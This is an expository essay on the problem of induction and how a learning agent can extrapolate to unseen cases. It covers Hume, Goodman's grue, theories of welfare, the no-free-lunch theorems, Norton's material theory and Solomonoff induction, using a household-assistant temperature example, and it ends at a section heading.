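# How a learning agent can reason about situations it has never encountered, and the limits of induction

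## Induction, extrapolation and Hume's problem

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Unlike a valid deduction, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Someone who has eaten many loaves of bread and found them all nourishing expects the next loaf to nourish too, but it might not. People, animals and computer programs that learn from experience all depend on induction, because their experience covers only a small part of what they have to deal with. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether anything justifies induction. It later became an engineering problem too, when computer scientists building systems that learn from examples had to decide how those systems should treat inputs unlike any of the examples.

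In an invented example, a household assistant records how comfortable one person feels at different room temperatures, using a score with no upper or lower limit, where higher means more comfortable. Its four records are 2 at 16 °C, 4 at 18 °C, 6 at 20 °C and 8 at 22 °C. The next evening, the thermometer shows 19 °C. This is a new case of a familiar kind, because the temperature is within the recorded range. A day at 40 °C is a case far outside the observed range, but the assistant can still put the number 40 into whatever rule it has learned. A case of a new kind arises if the person catches a fever, or if the assistant has to judge the comfort of the person's dog, because no record involves illness or dogs and no temperature reading represents either.

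All of these judgements are inductive, but only some are extrapolations, which are judgements about situations outside the range or kind the agent has experienced. Judging the 40 °C day or the fever requires extrapolation, while judging the 19 °C evening does not. The boundary can be blurry. A 20 °C evening with very humid air is familiar if only temperature affects comfort, but unfamiliar if humidity matters too. The agent therefore needs some view about which features matter to tell whether it is extrapolating.

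### Many rules for the same records

A hypothesis is a rule that assigns an outcome to every situation, including those not yet observed. The obvious hypothesis for the four records is that comfort equals the temperature T minus 14. It fits all of them exactly and predicts a comfort of 26 at 40 °C. Now subtract an extra term from it:

comfort = (T − 14) − 0.0002 × (T − 16)(T − 18)(T − 20)(T − 22)

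At each recorded temperature, one of the four brackets is zero, so the extra term is also zero and the fit stays exact. At 40 °C the brackets are 24, 22, 20 and 18. Their product is 190,080, so the extra term is about 38 and the rule predicts about −12.

| Temperature | T − 14 | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 18, 20, 22 °C | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 21 °C | 7 | 7.003 |
| 24 °C | 10 | 9.92 |
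| 30 °C | 16 | 13.3 |
| 40 °C | 26 | −12.0 |

The rules give almost the same predictions between the recorded temperatures, but their predictions diverge as the temperature moves outside that range. The coefficient 0.0002 is arbitrary. Changing it to 0.0001 makes the prediction at 40 °C about 7, and a suitable coefficient can give any other prediction. A fifth record would not solve the problem. A score of exactly 10 at 24 °C would rule out the curve in the table, but including (T − 24) as another factor in the product gives a new family of curves that fit all five records and disagree about 40 °C.

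Philosophers call this underdetermination: several hypotheses fit all the data but disagree about unobserved cases. A learner that settles on one prediction must have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey of how learning systems select their biases, use the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the observed instances. An assistant that considers only straight lines has such a bias and will predict 26. Most readers will rightly find this absurd, because people suffer at 40 °C, but they know that from observations outside these four records, which they too must extend to a new person and a new day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*,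 it is well known in machine learning that learning algorithms are effective only if they have an inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems express this point mathematically.

### Hume's argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify the step from observed to unobserved cases, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). The Enquiry version, in the section *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, opens with an agent that has no relevant experience. Hume argues that a man cannot discover the causes or effects of an "entirely new" object by examining it, however great his natural ability. Even with perfect reason, Adam could not have told from water's clearness and fluidity that it would drown him. Someone who sees one billiard ball roll towards another for the first time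 can conceive of a hundred outcomes, such as both balls stopping dead or the first bouncing straight back, and reason alone gives no ground for preferring any of them.

Judgements about matters of fact need experience, which supplies what Hume called constant conjunction. Flame, for example, has always come with heat, and bread of a certain look has always nourished us. But "such objects have always had this effect" is a different proposition from "other objects that look the same will have this effect", and something has to connect them. We see the colour of bread and feel its consistency, but we don't perceive whatever it is in bread that nourishes us. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, Hume wrote that if reason made the connection, it would rely on the principle that instances we have not experienced must resemble those we have, and that the course of nature stays the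 same. Later writers named this the Uniformity Principle. Hume recognised two sorts of argument that might establish it.

A demonstrative argument, as in geometry, proves conclusions whose denial is a contradiction. The Uniformity Principle has no such proof, because we can conceive without contradiction that nature changes its course. Hume imagined a body that falls from the clouds and resembles snow except that it tastes of salt or feels like fire. We can just as easily conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Since pure reasoning cannot rule these things out, it cannot prove that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

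That leaves probable argument, Hume's term for reasoning about matters of fact. All such reasoning goes from cause to effect or from effect to cause, and we learn about causes and effects from experience. We can apply past experience to a new case only by supposing that the new case resembles the old ones. A probable argument for the Uniformity Principle would therefore assume that very principle. Hume objects in the Treatise that "the same principle cannot be both the cause and effect of another."

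Hume also considered the reply that repeated experience reveals a power in bread to nourish, and that this power guarantees the same effect next time. He granted the power for the sake of argument, but asked why we expect to find it again wherever we find the same colour and consistency, since it is not among the qualities we perceive. Past experience shows at most that certain objects had the power at certain times, and extending that to other objects and later times is the very step that needs support. He concluded that we "suppose, but are never able to prove" the resemblance between objects we have experienced and those we have not.

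In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the Enquiry, Hume argued that custom or habit, rather than reasoning, leads us from past experience to expectations about the future. After we have met heat and flame together many times, the sight of flame makes us expect heat. One piece of evidence is the effect of repetition. We draw a conclusion from a thousand similar instances that we would not draw from one, although no single instance differs from the rest. Reasoning does not depend on repetition in this way, since we would draw the same conclusions from considering one circle as from surveying all the circles in the universe. Hume's remarks on infants and animals provide further evidence. A child who has burned a hand in a candle flame avoids every similar candle afterwards, and nobody supposes that the child reached this expectation through a subtle philosophical argument.

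### Why we extrapolate, and what would justify it

Hume's appeal to custom addresses why people and animals form expectations about what they have not observed. Whether those expectations deserve belief is a separate question. Hume distinguished the two when he imagined a critic who says that Hume's own conduct refutes his doubts. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he replied, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. The same distinction applies to the household assistant. A fact about how it was built, such as a restriction to straight lines, fully explains why it predicts 26 but leaves open whether anyone should believe the prediction.

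Scholars disagree about which question Hume meant to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a claim in cognitive psychology, that no process of reasoning produces our inductive beliefs. The more common reading adds the premise that an inference is unjustified if no chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion, and so the argument ends in scepticism about induction. Hume's text gives some support to the psychological reading, since he laid down rules for judging causes and effects and plainly thought some inductions better than others. The sceptical argument can be assessed whether or not Hume intended it, and most later work responds to that version.

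One response is that even if we cannot prove that the next loaf will nourish, perhaps we can prove that it probably will. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the case of an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If every proportion is equally likely at the outset, then after n white balls in N draws the probability that the next is white is (n + 1)/(N + 2). Ninety white balls in a hundred draws give 91/102, or about 0.89. The mathematics is not disputed, but it needs two inputs that it does not supply. One is a prior, the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data. The other is the assumption that all draws, past and future, come independently from the same fixed proportion, which is a precise version of the claim that the future resembles the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy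 therefore treats the calculation as clarifying what Hume's principle could mean, not as proving it. The calculation also does not help with the 40 °C day, because that day is not another draw from the same urn.

Other philosophers accept that justifying induction by induction is circular but deny that this does any harm. They argue that induction has mostly worked, so by induction it will mostly continue to work. James Van Cleve and David Papineau point out that this argument does not include its conclusion among its premises. It only uses a rule of inference to support that same rule, and even deduction has no better justification. Wesley Salmon objected that a perverse rule can be supported in the same way. Suppose that whenever most observed As are Bs, someone infers that most As are not Bs. This rule has mostly failed, so by its own logic it will succeed. Papineau concedes that the inductive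 defence will not persuade a sceptic, but he values it as a check on whether the beliefs we already hold are consistent. The defence gives little support to an agent that has to extrapolate, because whenever "T minus 14" predicts correctly between 16 and 22 °C, the curve that predicts −12 is also correct to within a few thousandths of a point.

### Goodman's "grue"

Hume's principle also fails to specify in what respect the future resembles the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one. Custom, too, requires a description of what has been repeated before it can form a habit.

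The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the point in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". For some future time t, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. The inference "all observed emeralds are green, so all emeralds are green" therefore has the same form as "all observed emeralds are grue, so all emeralds are grue", and both premises are true. The conclusions conflict over any emerald first examined after t, which should be green according to one and blue according to the other. No emerald has to change colour, because a grue emerald first examined after t may have been blue all along.

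The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" does not by itself show that "grue" is artificial or defective and "green" is not. Goodman argued that which word needs a time in its definition depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" apply to things that are observed before t and blue, or not observed before t and green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green": a thing is green if it is observed before t and grue, or not observed before t and bleen. "Blue" can be defined in the same way, so each pair of words is definable from the other.

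A similar redefinition works for the temperature rules. If we define a quantity U as T − 0.0002(T − 16)(T − 18)(T − 20)(T − 22), then U equals the ordinary temperature T at all four recorded points, and the rule that predicts −12 can be written as "U minus 14", which is as short as its rival. Preferring the simpler hypothesis therefore requires a measure of simplicity that does not change with the vocabulary.

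Goodman proposed that we rightly project words like "green" because they are entrenched, meaning that people have long used them in inductions. This is a plausible description of practice, but as a justification it faces Hume's problem again, since past use of a word supports future use only if the future resembles the past in that respect.

Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, attacks Goodman's supposed proof that no theory of induction could ever tell apart the different ways a past pattern can continue. On Norton's account, this proof was what Goodman added to the old problem that many continuations are possible. The proof requires the two vocabularies to be perfectly symmetrical, a demanding condition that the quantity U, for instance, does not meet. Above about 30 °C, U falls as the temperature rises, so two different temperatures can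 have the same U, and nobody can recover the thermometer reading from U alone. Such an asymmetry gives a learner a basis for choosing besides habit of speech, although one still has to argue that it bears on which rule is true.

Some philosophers draw a different conclusion from grue, that no single Uniformity Principle underlies all inductions. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and Norton hold that each induction rests on its own factual assumption, for instance that gems of one mineral share a colour. Further inductions support that assumption but rest on other assumptions, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, while Okasha suggests only that it may be less bad than a circle. Either way, the proposal implies that an agent such as the assistant should look for specific facts about how human bodies respond to heat, because a general licence to extrapolate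 would not help it.

### Welfare and preference

The assistant's scores concern comfort, which matters to the person mainly as a part or a sign of something broader. Welfare, or well-being, is how well or badly things go for an agent. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is intrinsically good for someone, in contrast to things such as wealth that are valuable only as a means. Something can be good without being good for the thing that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Likewise, an action may be morally admirable whether or not it was good for the person who did it.

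Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted accounts of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticizes this division but calls it standard. Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick challenged this view by describing a machine that would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they in fact wrote nothing. He expected most people to think it a mistake to plug in. Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and they can explain Nozick's verdict because the person wanted to write a novel and did not. But satisfying some desires seems to do no good. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Taking it would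 add many satisfied desires to a life without any evident benefit. Objective list theorists hold that some things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Critics find it élitist to tell people that something they neither enjoy nor want is good for them.

A preference is an agent's ranking of outcomes. Because it may rest on false beliefs, it can differ from the agent's welfare. If the person in the example asks for a room at 28 °C in the mistaken belief that hot air cures infections, the request is good evidence of their preference but poor evidence of their welfare. Ignorance can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and now has the chance to become a cook or a gardener outside the monastery. He has no conception of either life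 and chooses to stay, though one of them might have suited him better. Economists nevertheless came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, partly because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. Many desire theorists accept that preferences and welfare can differ, and count only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

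The accounts of welfare rarely conflict in ordinary life, because people mostly enjoy what they want, and mostly want things, like friendship, that would be on anyone's list of what makes a life go well. Everyday observations therefore fit all of the accounts about equally well, much as the four comfort scores fit both temperature rules. The accounts disagree in new kinds of cases, such as a life on Nozick's machine, where an agent's verdict will depend on which account it already held.

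## Why data alone do not settle unseen cases

On one widely held view, every extrapolation rests on an assumption that the data did not supply. Some of its defenders, including Sober, Okasha and Norton, add that the useful assumptions are specific to a subject matter. Infinitely many curves fit the household assistant's four comfort records. When the possible situations and outcomes are finite, counting the hypotheses that fit the data gives a short proof that observations alone favour no answer about an unseen case.

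### Counting the hypotheses that remain

Suppose there are n possible situations, each with k possible outcomes, and an agent has observed the outcome in m of them, where m is less than n. A hypothesis assigns one outcome to each situation. To fit the data, it must match the m observed outcomes, but it can assign any of the k outcomes to each of the other n − m situations, so k^(n−m) hypotheses fit. For any unseen situation, k^(n−m−1) of these hypotheses predict a given outcome, because the other n − m − 1 unseen situations can still have any outcome. This number is the same for every outcome, so the hypotheses that fit the data split evenly among the k possible answers.

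*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 hypotheses. Someone has tried six kinds and found none tasty. Two kinds, A and B, remain untried, so 2^(8−6) = 4 hypotheses fit the data.

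| Remaining hypothesis | Bowl A | Bowl B | Mistakes if one predicts "not tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| 2 | not tasty | tasty | 1 |
| 3 | tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| 4 | tasty | tasty | 2 |

Of the four hypotheses, two make bowl A tasty and two do not, and the same is true of bowl B. Predicting "tasty" for both bowls gives the same set of scores as predicting "not tasty" for both, but in reverse order. Trying bowl A would not help predict bowl B, because one of the two remaining hypotheses would make B tasty and the other would not.

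An agent that tries to avoid bias by giving every hypothesis the same prior probability learns nothing about unseen cases, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Each observation eliminates the hypotheses that conflict with it and leaves the rest equally probable. If there are n cases with k possible outcomes each, and the agent has observed m of them, then k^(n−m) hypotheses survive. Of these, k^(n−m−1) predict any given outcome in a particular unseen case, so the probability of that outcome is still 1/k. For example, the probability that bowl A is tasty is 1/2 before the first breakfast and still 1/2 after six bad ones. Holding back some observations as a test does not help, because even if the agent picks surviving hypotheses at random until one passes, its predictions for unseen cases are still random.

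Laplace's urn calculation also began from equal probabilities, but its predictions change with past draws because he gave equal probability to every proportion of white balls, not to every sequence of colours. His prior has an inductive bias towards repetition. It gives two white draws in a row a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 if all sequences are equally likely. If all sequences are equally likely, the next draw has a probability of 1/2 of being white even after a hundred white draws. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, thought that treating all sequences alike amounted to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

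According to learning theory, the mathematical study of when learned rules carry over to new data, a learner should choose from a small set of hypotheses, because a large set is likely to contain some that fit the data by luck. But there are many small sets. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. The learner observes that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. The obvious guess, that the output always equals the input, belongs to a set of 361 straight-line rules. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits too, but it maps 0 to 9 and belongs to a set of cubic rules that also has exactly 361 members. A learner restricted to either set does well if the true function is in that set and badly if it is the rule from the other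 set. Most people find the cubic set contrived because of an inductive bias they had before seeing the data.

### Wolpert's theorems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, stated general results of this kind, which came to be known as the no-free-lunch theorems. A learning algorithm here is any rule that takes a data set and returns a hypothesis. The theorems concern its off-training-set error, meaning its expected error on situations that the data did not include. Suppose that a wrong answer counts as one error and a right answer as none, and that every possible true function has equal weight. Then for any data set d and any two algorithms A and B,

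E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

where E stands for the expected value. With two outcomes, both sides equal 1/2. The scoring rule matters. If the assistant's penalty were the square of its error on a bounded comfort scale, a guess near the middle of the scale would do better on average than a guess at one end.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who have the same collection of learning algorithms. One uses cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest, and picks the algorithm that predicts the held-back part best. The other uses "anti-cross-validation" and picks the algorithm that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible true functions, the two do equally well on unseen cases. Wolpert cannot imagine a scientist who would prefer the second method, and he grants that it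 is hard to construct functions on which it wins, but the theorem guarantees that its wins, weighted by their size, balance its losses.

The tie between methods depends on giving all functions equal weight, which makes every unseen outcome a fresh coin flip. R. Bharat Rao and other early critics objected that learning is impossible in such a world by definition, and the tie is therefore unsurprising. Wolpert treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not claim that we live in such a world. His underlying result is that an algorithm's expected performance depends on how well it is aligned with P(f), the probability that each function f is the true one. Knowing that the real P(f) is not uniform is not enough to choose an algorithm, since some non-uniform distributions favour cross-validation and others favour its opposite. Wolpert also proves that algorithms tie again when we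 average over all possible distributions P(f), and he concludes that anyone who trusts an algorithm must argue for a particular P(f).

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over distributions repeats the unsupported equal weighting one level up, and that Wolpert needs to justify it. They seem right. The claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on a weighting that nobody has defended, and it fails in some settings. Gordon Belot proved that in several kinds of sequence prediction, no learner is best, but every learner has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other situations too.

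A weaker claim holds without any weighting. For every algorithm that uses data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. In the oatmeal table, whatever an algorithm predicts for bowls A and B, one of the four remaining hypotheses contradicts both predictions. If that hypothesis is true, an algorithm that always returns it would be right. So no algorithm can learn everything that some algorithm could learn.

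### Learning how to learn

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting result also applies to learning which biases work. People have faced many learning problems, and natural selection shaped their ancestors over billions of years, but this experience alone does not settle which bias is right for the next problem. Suppose an agent will face N problems, each with its own true function, and has seen the complete function for m of them, which is more than any real learner gets. If we treat each problem as a single situation and its complete function as the outcome, there are k^n possible outcomes. The same count then leaves k^((N−m)n) hypotheses about the whole series of problems, split evenly over every possible function for the next one.

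Suppose ten people each have a complete table of which of the eight bowls of oatmeal they find tasty, and the first nine tables are identical. All 256 tables remain possible for the tenth person, and for each table, exactly one remaining hypothesis predicts it. Expecting the tenth table to match the others is reasonable, but it requires a bias towards thinking that people resemble one another.

Ebtekar and colleagues make the same argument with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has one fixed function from the numbers 0–18 to the same range, and the population includes every such function. Each day the environment presents one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number. The numbers 4, 8 and 11 come up on the first three days, so every survivor's function returns those three correctly. If all functions were equally common at the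 start, only 1 in 19 survivors will get a new number right on day four, the same as chance, because a function's outputs for 4, 8 and 11 give no information about its other outputs. If simple functions were more common at the start, survivors do better than chance, because the function that returns its input unchanged is a simple one. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution was like this second case, because molecules combining at random form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

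The model leaves out mutation, which its infinite population makes unnecessary. It still shows that selection only filters an initial population and cannot by itself create a preference about untested cases. Past success therefore cannot be the ultimate justification for an inductive bias. A record of success supports a bias only for someone who already expects new problems to resemble old ones, which is Hume's circle applied to methods. An agent that starts with a suitable bias can still use its record to improve that bias. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a starting bias towards short computer programs. This idea, known as Solomonoff induction, is a version of the preference for simple hypotheses.

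The counting results also take the list of situations as given. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the argument informally to the choice of what to represent. Someone also has to choose the procedure for deciding whether a formal description is adequate, so the same question arises for that procedure. The assistant's records contain temperatures but no humidity readings. No calculation on those temperatures alone could reveal that humidity matters, and a program for checking the assistant's variables would need its own assumptions about which omissions to look for.

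### Justifying an algorithm relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any rule leading from data alone to predictions must have a bias. They deny that this undermines the standard learning algorithms, because most of these algorithms need a model as well as data. A model is the set of hypotheses under consideration, sometimes with a prior over them, and the user supplies a new one for each application. An assistant that considers only straight lines combines a general fitting method with a straight-line model. We can ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model it receives, and separately whether a straight line describes comfort well.

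The first of these questions has mathematical answers. The method called empirical risk minimization picks the hypothesis in the model that made the fewest errors on the data. Suppose that the model contains M hypotheses, and that the s observations and all future cases come independently from one fixed probability distribution. Then the chosen hypothesis has an expected error rate that exceeds the rate of the best hypothesis in the model by at most

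√(ln M / 2s)

With 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 observations, this is about 0.06, or six extra mistakes per hundred cases. A million hypotheses would raise it only to 0.08. Picking the hypothesis with the most errors comes just as close to the worst hypothesis in the model. Similarly, cross-validation approaches the best of the algorithms it compares, while anti-cross-validation approaches the worst. Anyone with reason to trust a model therefore has reason to prefer the standard methods, whatever the average over all possible functions.

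This is compatible with Wolpert's theorems because the guarantee compares the chosen hypothesis only with others in the same model. If outcomes were coin flips, even the best of a modest number of hypotheses would be wrong about half the time over a large range of situations, so a hypothesis that nearly matched it would be useless for prediction. The guarantee also covers error on all cases that might arise, including kinds already seen, while Wolpert counts only error on unseen ones. He argues that nobody can turn results of this kind into a preference about unseen cases without an assumption about P(f). Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the two measures of error are often nearly the same in practice.

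For extrapolation, the more serious limit is the condition that past and future cases come from one distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this condition can be relaxed a little, to processes whose statistics stay constant over time, but not much further. The assistant's records come from evenings between 16 and 22 °C. A thousand more such evenings would tighten its guarantee for the next similar evening, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover the 40 °C day. If comfort follows a straight line up to 40 °C, the prediction of 26 is correct, but the extrapolation rests entirely on that assumption, which needs support from outside these records.

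### Norton's material theory

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) argues that such support comes from facts about the subject matter. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. Chemists rely on inferences like the first after testing only a few samples, but the second is very weak. Norton attributes the difference to a fact about chemistry, which is that samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Similarly, finding that three residents of a town each own about £50,000 gives little reason to think that everyone there does, because no fact about people makes their wealth uniform like an element's melting point.

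On this theory, facts rather than universal rules license inductions. Norton calls such a fact a material postulate and holds that each one applies only within some domain. Adding a general condition to the rule, such as "generalize only about uniform kinds", does not help, because nobody can say what makes a kind uniform without mentioning particular facts or giving a circular definition. The postulate about elements includes the word "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points.

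Norton (2014), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, describes how Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and, from this one sample, announced the crystal form of the substance in general. She did not conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris, weighs a tenth of a gram or is roughly at room temperature, although all of this was true of her sample. Nineteenth-century research had established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, a result known as Haüy's Principle. This principle justified a confident generalization from one sample about crystal form, but not about location, weight or temperature.

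A practical advantage of the theory is that it places the risk of an induction in factual assumptions that people can examine. The general reliability of "some As are B, so all As are B" is hard to judge, but chemists can test whether different crystals of a substance have the same form. In the assistant's case, one relevant fact is that people lose heat less easily as the air approaches body temperature. This is a good reason to reject the predicted comfort score of 26 at 40 °C, though it does not determine the correct score. Norton goes further than Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who keep universal rules of induction and require the user to supply the local assumptions as inputs. He rejects all such rules, including the rule for updating probabilities on new data.

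### The regress objection

Both accounts lead to the regress described for grue, because people also learned their models and local facts by induction. Chemists came to believe that elements are uniform by examining samples of many elements, and that induction needed another fact to justify it. Someone chose a straight-line model because similar models had worked for similar quantities. The chain of assumptions either continues without end, becomes circular or stops at an unsupported assumption.

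Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that justifying an algorithm relative to a model leaves the model unjustified. They expect that trying to justify the model will lead almost immediately out of machine learning, to beliefs that people did not get from any learning algorithm. At that point we face Hume's original problem, which the no-free-lunch theorems have neither solved nor made worse. This modest reply fits their aim of showing that some algorithms are better than others once a model is in place. They also acknowledge that method and model are hard to separate in deep neural networks, the layered systems behind most current AI. There may therefore be no clearly stated assumption to examine.

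In the 2003 paper, Norton replied that the chain is harmless because following it back only means giving reasons for one scientific belief after another, as scientists routinely do. A defender of universal rules, by contrast, must justify a rule by an induction about inductions, and that induction by an induction about inductions about inductions, which nobody has ever carried out. Norton left open how the chain ends, but suggested that it might stop at brute facts of experience. At a 2008 symposium, John Worrall and Tom Kelly objected that a version of Hume's problem remained. One worry is that the chain leads back to a handful of particular observations, too few to support any substantial induction, so the process could never have started.

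In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2022) agrees with these critics that his first answer was inadequate. His revised answer is that scientific claims form a network and support one another in many directions, rather than in layers that rise from particular observations to general laws. For example, historians date some artefacts from written records and archaeology, physicists date them by radiocarbon, and each method has been used to check and calibrate the other. Scientists also adopt hypotheses before they have evidence for them, use them to justify further inferences, and then look for the missing support. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets circle the sun helped astronomers work out distances in the planetary system. It later gained independent support, unlike earlier hypotheses used for the same purpose.

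One objection to mutual support is that a false set of beliefs could hold together equally well. Norton answers that competition between such sets is unstable, because a small advantage in evidence helps establish further facts, which then support more inferences in favour of the same side. He cites the four-century dispute over dowsing, in which critics' successive findings reinforced one another until dowsing became a pseudoscience. This case is good evidence that real scientific disputes can end. His answer works less well for rivals that agree on everything observed so far, as the two temperature rules do between 16 and 22 °C, because neither has yet gained any advantage.

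The network reply also suits a mature science better than a new learner. Norton separates how facts support one another from what anyone believes, so a fact can license an inference even if the agent drawing the inference doesn't know that fact. An agent with little experience still has to decide which claims to treat as facts. Like the scientists, it can adopt a hypothesis provisionally and test it later. But many hypotheses fit its data, and by the counting result, the data don't determine which to try first.

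## The case for preferring simple hypotheses

Every agent needs an inductive bias. Norton holds that local facts license inductions, so he thinks an agent needs a different bias for each subject. A rival view is that one general bias towards simple hypotheses, known as Occam's razor, serves every subject. This view is most attractive when an agent enters a field where it knows no local facts. The agent has no counterpart to Haüy's Principle, but it can still compare how simple its hypotheses are, provided that simplicity can be defined for hypotheses on any subject. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a definition in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it mathematically rigorous.

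### How Solomonoff induction works

Solomonoff's method predicts the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Anything a computer can store, including comfort scores and emerald colours, can be written as such a sequence.

1. Treat every program for some chosen computer as a hypothesis. The computer must be universal, meaning that it can run any procedure that any other computer can run. Each program prints a sequence, which serves as its prediction of all observations, past and future.
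2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight. The method counts only programs that are not extensions of other counted programs, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.
3. Delete every program whose output conflicts with the observations.
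4. Predict by weighted vote. The probability that the next item is 1 is the combined weight of the surviving programs that print 1 next, divided by the combined weight of all the survivors.

Suppose only three programs survive. A 10-bit program prints 0 next, while a 12-bit and a 13-bit program print 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1, so the probability of 0 is 8/11, or about 0.73. If the next item is 1, the 10-bit program drops out and the 12-bit program has two thirds of the remaining weight. The full method also covers hypotheses that give only probabilities. Each observation then multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that observation.

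The method keeps every hypothesis that fits but weights them unequally, since equal weights would teach an agent nothing about unseen cases.

### The bound on total error

Suppose a program of L bits prints the actual sequence. The method never deletes this program, so the combined weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2^(−L). That combined weight starts at no more than 1, and each observation multiplies it by the probability the method had assigned to that observation. The product of these probabilities is therefore at least 2^(−L), however long the sequence.

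Let the error of a prediction be 1 minus the probability p that the method gave to the true outcome. Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), adding up the errors gives a bound that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also reports:

total error ≤ ln(2^L) ≈ 0.69 L

If the shortest correct program has 100 bits, the errors over an unlimited future add up to at most 69, so they must shrink towards zero. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports that in 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound on expected error for sequences that involve chance. This bound holds whenever a computer could calculate the true probabilities.

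Solomonoff's bound is the strongest argument for a universal bias. The guarantee for empirical risk minimization requires past and future cases to come independently from one distribution, but Solomonoff's bound assumes only that some program generates the observations. It therefore applies equally to emeralds, weather and human comfort.

### A million to one against grue

Suppose an agent examines emeralds one after another and records 0 for green and 1 for blue. The "green" program prints 0 forever. The "grue" program prints 0 until a changeover date and 1 from then on. If specifying the date and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the grue program's weight is 2^20 times smaller than the green program's.

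| Emeralds examined so far | Weight of "green" : weight of "grue" |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 : 1 |
| One, green, before the changeover | 1,048,576 : 1 |
| A million, all green, before the changeover | 1,048,576 : 1 |
| One after the changeover, and it is blue | 0 : 1 |

Both programs print 0 for every emerald before the changeover, so those observations never change the odds between them. They do rule out other programs, such as those that switch to blue earlier, so a thousand green emeralds support "green" better than one does. But when the agent compares only "green" and this version of "grue", its near certainty about the first emerald after the changeover comes entirely from the prior.

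If "grue" is true, the agent gives the true colour of that emerald a probability of less than one in a million. Its error on this first observation of the new kind is almost 1, the largest possible. The agent then deletes the "green" program and predicts correctly afterwards. This single error is well within the bound, which limits the total error but does not limit when errors occur.

The bound limits how often the agent can be confidently wrong. Each time the agent gives the true outcome a probability of 1% or less, it uses up at least 6.6 of the L bits, so with a 100-bit program this can happen at most 15 times. However, all 15 errors can fall in unfamiliar situations. After ten thousand mild evenings, the heavily weighted programs that remain make similar predictions about mild evenings, but they may differ about a heatwave or a fever. A limit on total errors therefore doesn't guarantee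 that the agent will judge its first heatwave correctly.

### The choice of programming language

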